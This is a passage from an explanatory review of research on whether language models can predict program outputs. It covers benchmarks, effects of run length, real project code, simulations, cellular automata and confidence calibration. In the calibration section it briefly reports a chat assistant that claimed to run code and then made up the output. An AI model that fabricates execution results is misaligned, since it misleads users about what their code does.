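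Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the pairs. The last column is the product of its scores on the two tasks, which is the share of pairs it would get right if success on one task were independent of success on the other.

| Source of the programs | Lines that run | New input | Both right | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| HumanEval (coding exercises) | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
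| PythonSaga (more complex programs) | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |

Hasanov and colleagues argue that the combined score is a better test of whether a model understands how a program runs, but their results give this little support. A model that understood some programs and not others would tend to get both questions right or both wrong, so its combined score would be clearly higher than the last column. The combined score is almost the same as the last column, including for Grok 4 and GPT-5 Mini, so the two tasks seem to measure largely separate skills.

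Finding an input is also easier in some ways, because many inputs may reach the same branch while only one list of lines is correct. Llama 3.2 3B never got the lines right in any of the three collections, but it found a suitable input for 4% to 21% of the programs.

### Pattern matching or following rules?

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that language models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules they are given. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues reached a similar view three years earlier in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023). They swapped the names of built-in Python functions and asked models to write code that took the swap into account. The models failed, and some of the larger ones were more confident in their wrong answers than the smaller ones. On this view, a model predicts outputs well as long as the code has its usual meaning, and more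 training strengthens the model's reliance on that meaning.

One reply is that people make the same kind of mistake, and nobody concludes that they can't follow rules. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the output of ten short programs. One program called functions named "add_1" and "twice" that left the variable unchanged, and about half of the participants got it wrong. In another, 59% of answers treated the last line of a loop as if it were outside the loop when two blank lines came before it, compared with 15% without the blank lines. More experienced programmers were slowed down more when a program used + both to add numbers and to join pieces of text.

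Misleading names have less consistent effects. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 600 predictions from 50 computer science students for *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. The students got only 40% right on the original code. Misleading names lowered this by 2.4 points overall, but accuracy fell from 43% to 26% in JavaScript and rose from 38% to 50% in Python. Each of these four percentages is based on only about 60 answers, so much of the difference could be chance. New names combined with a scrambled order of execution lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

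These studies show that someone can know the rules and still be misled by a familiar sign. But a fall from 98% to 7% is far more than occasional slips would explain. Neither study tested people on a redefined language with the rules in front of them, so we don't know how well a careful programmer would do on PLSemanticsBench.

The best models' results are better evidence against the pattern-matching view. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one point when familiar operators changed meaning in short programs, and Gemini 3 Pro got every input right for 97% of the CRUXEval functions. Memorised outputs can't explain either result. The pattern-matching view may well describe QwQ 32B reading rules in very small steps, but it is wrong about language models in general.

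Gemini's performance still depends on familiarity, as its 30-point loss on the large generated programs shows. Most of that loss also occurred with unfamiliar symbols, so it seems to come more from having to look up every symbol in a long program than from interference from the symbols' old meanings. Gemini may have learned to handle redefined operators from its training data, since Python and C++ both let programmers redefine the plus sign. If so, following a stated rule is itself a learned pattern, and the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

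## Real programs with short and long inputs

The functions in CRUXEval finish within a few steps, so results on them give little evidence of how accuracy changes as a computation grows. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly for *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* by keeping the program the same and lengthening its input. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs and gave them to four models without tools. They ran three of the models both with high reasoning and with reasoning off.

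Of the 400 cases, 340 are solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, and 30 are textbook algorithms. The remaining 30 call the same Python library routine, each with a different input.

### Four questions about one program

One of the contest solutions, abc310_e, reads a string of zeros and ones. It considers every unbroken stretch of the string and combines the digits in it from left to right with NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both digits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The program counts the stretches that come to 1. It does this in one pass, shown here with new variable names:

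```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in text:
    if digit == '0':
        new_zeros, new_ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        new_zeros, new_ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += new_ones
    zeros, ones = new_zeros, new_ones
print(total)
```

Here zeros and ones are the numbers of stretches ending at the current digit that come to 0 and to 1. For the input 00110, the loop runs five times:

| Digit | zeros | ones | total |
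|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, which makes the loop run 1,002 times. Chen and colleagues asked four questions about each case, and for this one the correct answers are:

| Question | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 00110 | 9 |
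| Final output, longer run | "01" 501 times | 251502 |
| State inside the loop, after 501 iterations | "01" 501 times | total = 63250, ones = 500, new_ones = 500 |
| State after the loop | "01" 501 times | total = 251502, ones = 2, new_ones = 2 |

For the two state questions, the researchers added a few lines that make the program print certain variables and stop. The model had to predict all of those variables correctly.

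### A shortcut through the long loop

The longer input of abc310_e is so regular that nobody needs to go through all 1,002 iterations. The first few pairs of digits show the pattern:

| Pair | Added to total by the 0 | Added to total by the 1 | total after the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Pair number k adds 2k, so after m pairs

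total = 2 + 4 + … + 2m = m(m + 1)

With 501 pairs, this gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. The input also includes the length of the string, so a model that detects the pattern doesn't have to count the digits. The state inside the loop is nearly as easy to work out. After 501 iterations, the program has processed 250 pairs and one more 0, which adds 500, so total is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250.

The study does not establish whether any model did this. A model could also have traced the loop, or recognised the contest problem and solved it in some other way.

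A small side experiment suggests that knowing a shortcut may not be enough to predict a program's output. Chen and colleagues took 12 hard programs and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about each one, such as a recurrence, but not the final result. The number of correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when the model gave only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also had to explain itself. In some of the wrong answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

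### How much accuracy fell

The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were correct. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the provider's minimal setting, which may still allow a little reasoning.

| Model and reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
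| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

With high reasoning, the best and worst models were 11 points apart on the shorter runs and 49 points apart on the state after the loop. A test with only short runs would have made the models look much more alike than they are.

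The state inside the loop was harder to predict than the final output of the longer run, even though the program reaches that state earlier, so the number of steps can't be the only difficulty. To predict the state, a model has to give several values and stop at exactly the right iteration. A model may also get the final output right by solving the contest problem with its own method, without computing the intermediate values of the program's variables.

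For the Python programs, Chen and colleagues paired each model's answer on a shorter input with its answer on a longer one. Of the 2,397 pairs, 528 were right only on the shorter input and 147 only on the longer. Most of the 147 came from models with reasoning off, which were wrong so often that a few lucky answers at either length are unsurprising. With high reasoning, 339 pairs were right only on the shorter input and 26 only on the longer.

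These scores are hard to explain with a constant error rate per step. At a constant rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would drop from 93% to 77% if the longer runs were only about 3.6 times as long as the shorter ones. In abc310_e, the loop runs 200 times as often with the longer input, which would reduce a 93% score to practically zero. If other cases have similar ratios, either the models must be skipping much of the work or their errors must be concentrated in certain programs.

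The study includes no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 series models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were the best models in Mohsenvand's arithmetic tests and might well do better here too, but they have not been tested on this benchmark. Neither have the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### The network-simplex routine

The 30 library cases were far harder than the rest. They use the network-simplex routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network by starting with one plan and changing it repeatedly until no change lowers the cost. Each change depends on the plan that the previous ones produced.

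GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and none of the 60 about program state. The other six settings produced no correct answers. An answer had to match the true output byte for byte, but ignoring spaces and line breaks at the ends would have made only five more answers correct across all seven settings.

The routine has many more branches than the typical program in the benchmark. By a standard count, it has 88 independent paths through its code, while the median for the Python contest programs is 16. But Chen and colleagues found that, across the whole benchmark, programs with higher counts did not consistently cause more errors. They also warn that a single routine can't represent library code in general. The models' scores on this routine are too close to zero to tell which of its features causes the trouble.

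### Separating length from everything else

Chen and colleagues caution against attributing models' failures on longer runs to the length of the run, because a longer input also changes which branches the program takes, how large its values get and how long the answer is. In abc310_e, the answer grows from one digit to six, and the longer input is far more regular than the short one, which could make the answer easier to predict.

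They therefore fitted a statistical model to 8,721 predictions about 313 Python programs, adjusting for the question, the source of the program, the model setting and the peak amount of data the program held. Each doubling of the run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase, so they found no clear separate effect of length. When they added a measure of the total data held over the whole run, the estimated increase per doubling rose to about 20% and became statistically significant. But that measure rises so closely with length that their effects are hard to separate.

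This analysis is weaker evidence against an effect of length than it may seem. It adjusts for the question, which removes the average difference between shorter and longer runs, so it mostly compares different programs with each other. A program that runs for a million steps may be simpler than one that runs for a thousand, and such differences could hide a large effect of length within any one program.

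Length is easier to isolate in artificial programs. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes programs with no loops or branches, just 10 to 50 simple instructions acting on a fixed number of variables. In tests with one type of instruction at a time, GPT-4 did better than most of the other models, but it too became less accurate on programs with 30 instructions. Rahmani's shuffling programs isolate length even better because values only move between variables without changing. These experiments show that length alone can cause errors, at least in those models, but not how much of the 16-point fall on real programs it explains.

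Chen and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include a similar test on real programs, which would add repetitions of the same work while keeping the branches, the size of the values and the form of the answer as constant as possible.

### Faults in longer programs

A program can also be long in the sense of having many lines, whatever the length of its run. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested how this affects models' ability to find faults in C programs. Their 500 tasks come from the same software verification competition that Sultan and colleagues used. Each task asks whether a program has a certain property on every possible input, such as always terminating or never accessing memory it shouldn't. In half of the tasks the answer is no. One of the shorter programs does essentially this:

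```
unsigned int x = any_number();
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If x starts even, it reaches 0 and the loop ends. If it starts odd, it reaches 1, and subtracting 2 would make it negative. This type of variable can't be negative, so the value wraps around to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd. x therefore never reaches 0, and the program runs forever. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but predicted that x would eventually reach 0.

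The small model Qwen3-8B detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models, detected 92.0% of violations overall and 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Both ran with thinking mode off, but they were prompted to go through the code step by step.

For most models, accuracy hardly fell with length when the property did hold. Qwen3-8B still correctly judged 89% of such programs with more than 100 lines. This is probably because a model that overlooks something in a program without a fault still gives the right verdict, whereas in a faulty program it may overlook the fault. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 1,069 missed violations. It found that in 44% of them the tested model had not considered the input or path that triggers the fault, and in another 27% the tested model had found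 the fault but dismissed it as harmless.

Bayer and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces from a tool that analyses all of a program's possible inputs at once. With thinking mode on, the trained model detected 91.7% of violations in the shortest programs and 57.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Training raised both rates, but detection was still much lower in the longer programs.

### Code from working projects

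Contest solutions and verification tasks are mostly self-contained, but code in working software calls other files and libraries, which can make even a single line hard to predict. In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of 744 real projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the executions. They used these recordings to make 4,495 questions about single statements, short blocks, loops, branches and whole functions.

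None of the 14 models got more than 50% of single Python statements right. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got less than 30% of single C statements right. On blocks of three statements, it scored about 20% in Python and under 10% in C. Arithmetic and calls to other functions were the hardest. Models could often tell how many times a loop runs, perhaps because the number sometimes appears in the code, as in "range(100)", but they had more trouble predicting values after the loop. Every model did better when Roy and colleagues asked for a rough range instead of an exact value and included three examples.

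These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are outdated. But a long run can't explain errors on a single statement, and newer models have also had trouble with project code. In *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context*, Liu (2026) gave six models 135 problems from ten popular Python projects. They predicted 28% of the outputs correctly, compared with 80% on a sample of CRUXEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them on the project code, scored 34% there and 89% on the CRUXEval sample. Many of the project inputs and outputs were objects with several layers of data, which CRUXEval doesn't have.

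DeepSeek-R1 got 32% in Liu's test but 69% in *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses project code. *RepoReasoner* hid the expected value in a project's own tests, gave models the files that the test uses, and asked them to fill in the value. A typical answer is short, such as the dimensions of a table, which may be why the scores are so much higher than Liu's. With new input values in the tests, DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 65% and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell from 67% to 59%, so both may have memorized some of the original answers.

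The type of question also seems to matter more than the length of the run. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 480 questions about 12 large Python projects. The models could open the project's files but not run any code. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 37.7% of the questions correctly. The table gives its score on six types of question and the median number of lines that ran in the tests used for each type.

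| What the model had to predict | Lines run | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the program raises and how it handles them | 515 | 64% |
| The path through one function | 987 | 70% |
| Which assignment each value came from | 1,030 | 7% |
| Values of variables | 3,094 | 48% |
| The path through several functions | 5,953 | 26% |
| Whether a property holds in all the tests | 9,042 | 81% |

The highest score is on the questions with the longest runs, probably because many of them need only a yes or no, which a model can often give without following the run. The 7% score comes from questions with long answers, where one wrong item makes the whole list wrong. Still, only 7% of the 299 wrong GPT-5.4 answers that Taherkhani and colleagues examined were near misses or formatting errors. In one question, the program made 44 links between an assignment and a later use of the value, but the model listed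 260 because it continued into functions that the question did not cover.

The model sometimes made errors even when it followed the correct path. For example, it might go through the right loop but report a variable's value from an earlier iteration, or overlook a change the program made when it created an object.

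## Scientific simulations and other expensive programs

Most of the programs in the experiments so far finish quickly, so anyone who wants the output can run them. Prediction is more useful for programs that take a lot of computation, such as a crash simulation that an engineer wants to repeat for thousands of car designs.

In *SURGE*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025) tested whether a language model could predict the outputs of many kinds of programs, including some that take a long time to run. They wrote or collected 1,160 problems in eight areas and gave them to 21 models. The table shows the scores out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average, when it wrote out its reasoning.

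| Area | Problems | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs in seven languages | 150 | exact match | 65 (Rust) to 96 (Python) |
| Contest solutions | 150 | exact match | 82 |
| Scientific computing | 150 | mixed | 63 |
| Code from whole repositories | 60 | mixed | 62 |
| Long-running algorithms | 150 | mixed | 41 |
| Checking proofs in the language Lean | 150 | verdict and error messages | 34 |
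| Programs with bugs | 150 | overlap with the real error message | 17 (C++) to 62 (Python) |
| C++ code that depends on the compiler | 200 | overlap with the real output | 18 |

Lyu and colleagues marked every answer as either right or wrong in only the first two areas. For numerical simulations, they used relative error, so an answer of 98 is off by 2% when the true value is 100. For sorting tasks, they used rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of two lists matches. A list of five items with two neighbours swapped gets 0.9, even though the output is wrong. So the 63 for scientific computing is not a share of correct answers and can't be compared with the 82 for contest solutions.

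Written reasoning raised Claude's score on scientific computing by only 2 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 5, but it raised Claude's score on short C++ programs from 73 to 91. A numerical simulation probably has too many steps to write out, so the models had to estimate the result with or without written reasoning.

On the long-running algorithms, accuracy fell as the programs took longer to run, and above one second even the best models got hardly any answers right. A computer can run millions of simple steps in a second, while Meta's CWM had room to write out about 5,700. A model needs a shortcut to predict the output of a program with more steps than it can write out. One program found the shortest tour through a set of cities by trying every route. The models understood what it did but often couldn't give the length of the tour.

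Larger models usually did better. Among Qwen's coding models, the average score for direct answers rose with every increase in size, from 13 at 0.5 billion parameters to 41 at 32 billion. But among Qwen's general chat models, one with 14 billion parameters scored 13, while one with 1.5 billion scored 19. On the Lean proofs, the smallest chat model scored 42 and Claude scored 18 when both answered directly. Half of the proofs are correct, and small models tend to accept them all, while stronger models check for errors and report some that don't exist.

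Lyu and colleagues also trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to predict Lean's error messages for faulty proofs. Scores rose with model size and the amount of training. The experiment included no simulations, so it is weak evidence that more training would help models predict their outputs.

*SURGE* tested models from 2024 and January 2025, so its scores are out of date. In the October 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted most outputs of the longer runs correctly but still failed almost completely on the network-simplex routine.

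### When a simulation can be skipped

Cellular automata are simulations simple enough to show exactly when a shortcut exists. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, which all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and two of them start like this from a single black cell:

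```
  Rule 90           Rule 30

     #                 #
    #.#               ###
   #...#             ##..#
  #.#.#.#           ##.####
```

In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, each new cell is 1 when the sum of its neighbours is odd and 0 when it is even. The same additions produce Pascal's triangle, which is why rule 90 has a formula.

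Consider all the routes that start at the first black cell and move one place left or right at every step. A route of n steps ends k places to the right of the start if (n + k)/2 of its moves go right, so the number of such routes is

C(n, (n + k)/2)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The cell at offset k is black after n steps if this number is odd. If n + k is odd, no route ends there and the cell is white.

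Even the binomial coefficient, which can be enormous, doesn't have to be computed. C(n, m) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where m has one. For the cell at offset 48,576 after a million steps, m is 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by 19 zeros. One million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. Two places further right, m is 524,289. In binary, this ends in a 1 and one million ends in a 0, so that cell is white.

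Computing the millionth row of the cellular automaton rule 90 one row at a time would take about a trillion cell updates. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) explain in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that simulating n rows takes a number of updates that grows with n², while finding one cell of rule 90 takes only about log n steps. A language model could find that cell in a few lines of written reasoning.

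Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell copies its left neighbour's colour, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. But nobody knows a comparable formula for the column below the first black cell. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram offered prizes for three questions about this column and reported that it had not started to repeat within a billion steps. His third question is whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of computation. The *Rule 30* web page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a hobby project, listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

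Recent results rule out some simple shortcuts. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never settles on one colour, which would have been the simplest shortcut. It could still settle into a longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine that finds the colour by reading the binary digits of n, from the lowest up, would need at least 8,191 internal states. Any such method would therefore be far more complicated than the one for rule 90.

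Natal and Al-saadi save a modest amount of work on any such automaton, including rule 30, by combining several steps into one larger rule. A rule that jumps five steps depends on 11 cells and needs a table of 2,048 entries. The table doubles with every extra cell, so the jumps can grow only slowly, roughly as log n. Since the direct method takes about n² updates, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) treats any improvement on n² as interesting, even one that falls well short of a formula.

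Other features of rule 30 are easy to predict. The diagonals parallel to the right edge all repeat, although the 54th does so only after 4,194,304 rows. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the starting row is random, every later cell has exactly a 50% chance of being black. So about half the cells in a long row will be black, even if we can't predict which ones.

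### Predicting many steps ahead

Without a formula, a network has to work through the steps, either inside its forward passes or by writing them out one at a time. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares the two approaches on cellular automata with 20 cells. The networks saw ten successive rows produced by a rule that had not appeared in training, so they had to infer the rule before they could apply it. A transformer with four layers predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time. Versions trained to predict a later row directly were correct 40% of the time at two steps ahead and less than 25% at three or four. Adding layers improved accuracy up to about six layers, but making the layers wider hardly helped. A network that learned to write out the intermediate rows was almost perfect up to four steps ahead.

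The researchers tested language models by turning the task into a game in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands depending on what they and their neighbours did in the last round. With seven friends and five rounds to learn from, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 72% of predictions right one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead. The true figures may be nearer 90%, because the researchers used a smaller model to read the answers from the replies, and it read them correctly only about 80% of the time. Gemini probably had trouble finding the rule rather than applying it repeatedly, since its score barely fell over the three extra rounds. With 20 friends and rules that depended on neighbours up to two seats away on each side, no model scored above 10%.

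A network can have high average accuracy and still fail completely on long computations. The Collatz sequence halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes networks that learned to take many of these steps at once. Starting from an odd number, one loop applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and another halves it until it is odd again. From 7, the first loop runs three times and gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once and gives 13. The best networks got 99.7% of 100,000 test cases right, but one of them failed every case in which the first loop ran 11 times or more. Such cases are rare, because each extra run of the loop halves the share of numbers that need it.

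#### When each prediction feeds the next

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which gives the next state, from a simulator, which can chain predictions into a longer run that still obeys the rules of its world. A model can be a good predictor but a bad simulator. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) demonstrated this on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. The networks saw eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to produce the next eight. A run counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

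A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the runs. It predicted the frames one at a time, and each prediction became part of its next input. A wrong cell can therefore affect a 3 × 3 block in the next frame, a 5 × 5 block in the one after, and the whole grid within four frames.

If errors in different cells were independent, 99.9% accuracy per cell would give about 60% correct runs, and 96.3% would give almost none. The network got many more runs right, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain runs. It probably got the rule wrong in those runs, because it made no errors when trained on a single known rule, the Game of Life.

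Small changes to the design removed most of the failures. A two-layer transformer predicted 99.9% of runs correctly, up from 25.8%, when each cell's input also included its neighbourhood in the previous frame, so each situation appeared together with its outcome. Another design, with only 2,600 parameters, made no errors. Guo and Liu also tested the Game of Life on a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually cleans it up. It got 42.2% of runs right when it generated all eight frames together. The same network got 99.9% right when it finished each frame and used it to predict the next.

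#### Physical systems

Physical simulations rarely need exact answers, so errors can build up more gradually. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models a list of three-digit numbers from a simulation of two substances separating in a metal alloy. The numbers recorded the state at several points along a line at successive moments. The models continued the list without an equation, instructions or extra training.

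Given at least ten earlier moments, the model with 8 billion parameters predicted the next one about as accurately as simple numerical solvers that had the equation. A finer grid, which doesn't normally hurt a solver, made the model's predictions worse because the model had to write more numbers for each moment. When the models predicted many moments in a row, their errors grew roughly as a power of the number of steps. If an error grows with the square of the number of steps, for example, doubling the steps makes it four times as large. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts by this method would probably fail much sooner.

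Bao and colleagues do not suggest using language models as solvers, and other kinds of network may suit such tasks better. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on video needed fewer examples than a language model to learn Langton's ant, an automaton in which a single moving "ant" recolours a grid, and that the video model's advantage grew with the number of steps to predict.

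### Surrogates trained on one simulator

Engineers build a surrogate by running the simulator on a sample of inputs and training a small model on the results. Suppose each run takes an hour and the surrogate needs 1,000 training runs. If the engineers want results for 100,000 designs, the surrogate saves about 99,000 hours of computing, but if they want only 500, running the simulator for every design would take less time.

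Surrogates can be quite accurate. The survey *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) mentions one that explains at least 95% of the variance in each of 12 outputs. At 95%, the typical error is about 22% of the output's standard deviation (the square root of the remaining 5%). That is accurate enough to sort promising designs from poor ones, but perhaps not to certify a bridge.

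Unlike a surrogate, a language model can read any program and needs no runs of the simulator. But a surrogate only has to learn how one program's output varies over a limited range of inputs, which is often far simpler than the steps that produce the output. Outside that range, the surrogate may be badly wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore argues that a surrogate should not silently replace its simulator, and that an AI system should return to the simulator when an input is unlike the training data. A surrogate also reproduces the simulator's errors about the world.

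The same idea extends to machine-learning training runs and, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes, to simulated societies of AI agents.

### Writing a solver and running it

A language model with access to a computer can avoid most of this by writing a simulation and running it. The hard part is getting the code right. After that, a longer run takes more compute but doesn't give the model more chances to make a mistake.

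*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 168 tasks from classic computer-graphics papers, covering fluids, cloth, colliding objects and four other areas. The agent received a description of what should happen and code that set up the scene, and had 30 minutes to write the solver, which computes each new state from the last. A solver that failed to run scored zero. Otherwise, the score was the average of two marks, one for how well a video of the simulation matched the description and one for how well the motion obeyed physical laws, such as conservation of mass.

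| Model | Solvers that ran properly | Tasks scoring at least 60 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 41% | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79% | 37% | 46.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38% | 8% | 17.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the videos, so its two-point lead over Claude means little. It was 26 points ahead on rods and strands but 24 points behind on cloth and shells. Newer models might do much better, but Jiang and colleagues did not test any from the GPT-6 series.

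These tasks begin with a description, so the agent also has to choose the right equations. If the program already exists but takes too much computation to run, writing another one helps only if it takes less. For rule 90, a model could write a few lines that compare binary digits, but no known program computes the centre column of rule 30 with nearly as little work.

Even with a working solver, someone has to predict which settings will give an accurate enough result without using too much computation. Halving the spacing of a two-dimensional grid quadruples the number of points and often doubles the number of time steps, so the run can take eight times as much computation. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to choose such settings for 11 physics simulators. The models' first guesses were good enough in 45% to 62% of tasks, and in 34% to 50% when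 the result had to be very accurate. Including worked examples in the prompt raised success on the first guess by 17% to 29%.

When the models could run the simulator up to ten times and adjust, they succeeded in 66% to 81% of tasks. But they were 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a simple program that scans through the possible settings, so Cao and colleagues recommend that models call such a program instead of choosing settings themselves.

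## Whether models know when their predictions are wrong

A wrong prediction does less damage if the model reports low confidence in it, because the user then has a reason to check it by running the program. Chat assistants do not always give that warning. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which people asked an assistant to run code. In one, the assistant replied "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and then made up the output.

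Researchers usually ask for confidence as a percentage. A model might answer that a function returns 42 and add that it is 90% sure.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model predicts the outputs of ten programs, and states 90% confidence for five of them and 60% for the other five:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

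The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and find the difference between the average confidence and the share right in each bin. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Here each bin holds half of the predictions, so

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

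The stated confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

The Brier score treats each prediction separately. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% adds only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. For the ten predictions,

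Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

Lower is again better.

This model got six of the ten outputs right, so its ECE would be zero if it stated 60% confidence every time. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) notes that a forecaster who always reports the overall rate is calibrated. Such a forecaster still lacks discrimination, the ability to give right predictions more confidence than wrong ones.

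The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong one does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Stating 60% every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as assigning confidences at random would give on average.

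The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it splits into three parts:

0.225 = 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24

The first part of the Brier score is the average squared calibration error of the bins. The second, called resolution, measures how far the accuracy in each bin lies from the overall 60%, and it lowers the score. The third is 0.6 × 0.4, which depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 98% of the time therefore gets a very good Brier score by stating 98% confidence in every answer, even if it cannot tell which answers are wrong.

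In practice, confidence signals with similar calibration can also differ widely in discrimination. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two confidence signals from a small model that answers questions about images. On clean images, a calibration plot showed hardly any difference between them, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, while a signal from inside the network reached 0.92.

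### Three sources of confidence

A model can state its confidence before it attempts a problem, based only on the program, or afterwards, when it can also use its own working as evidence. Confidence stated beforehand is useful for deciding whether to let the model predict the output or to run the program instead.

The third source is the network's token probabilities. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. This does not require asking the network another question, but many companies do not release these probabilities for their models.

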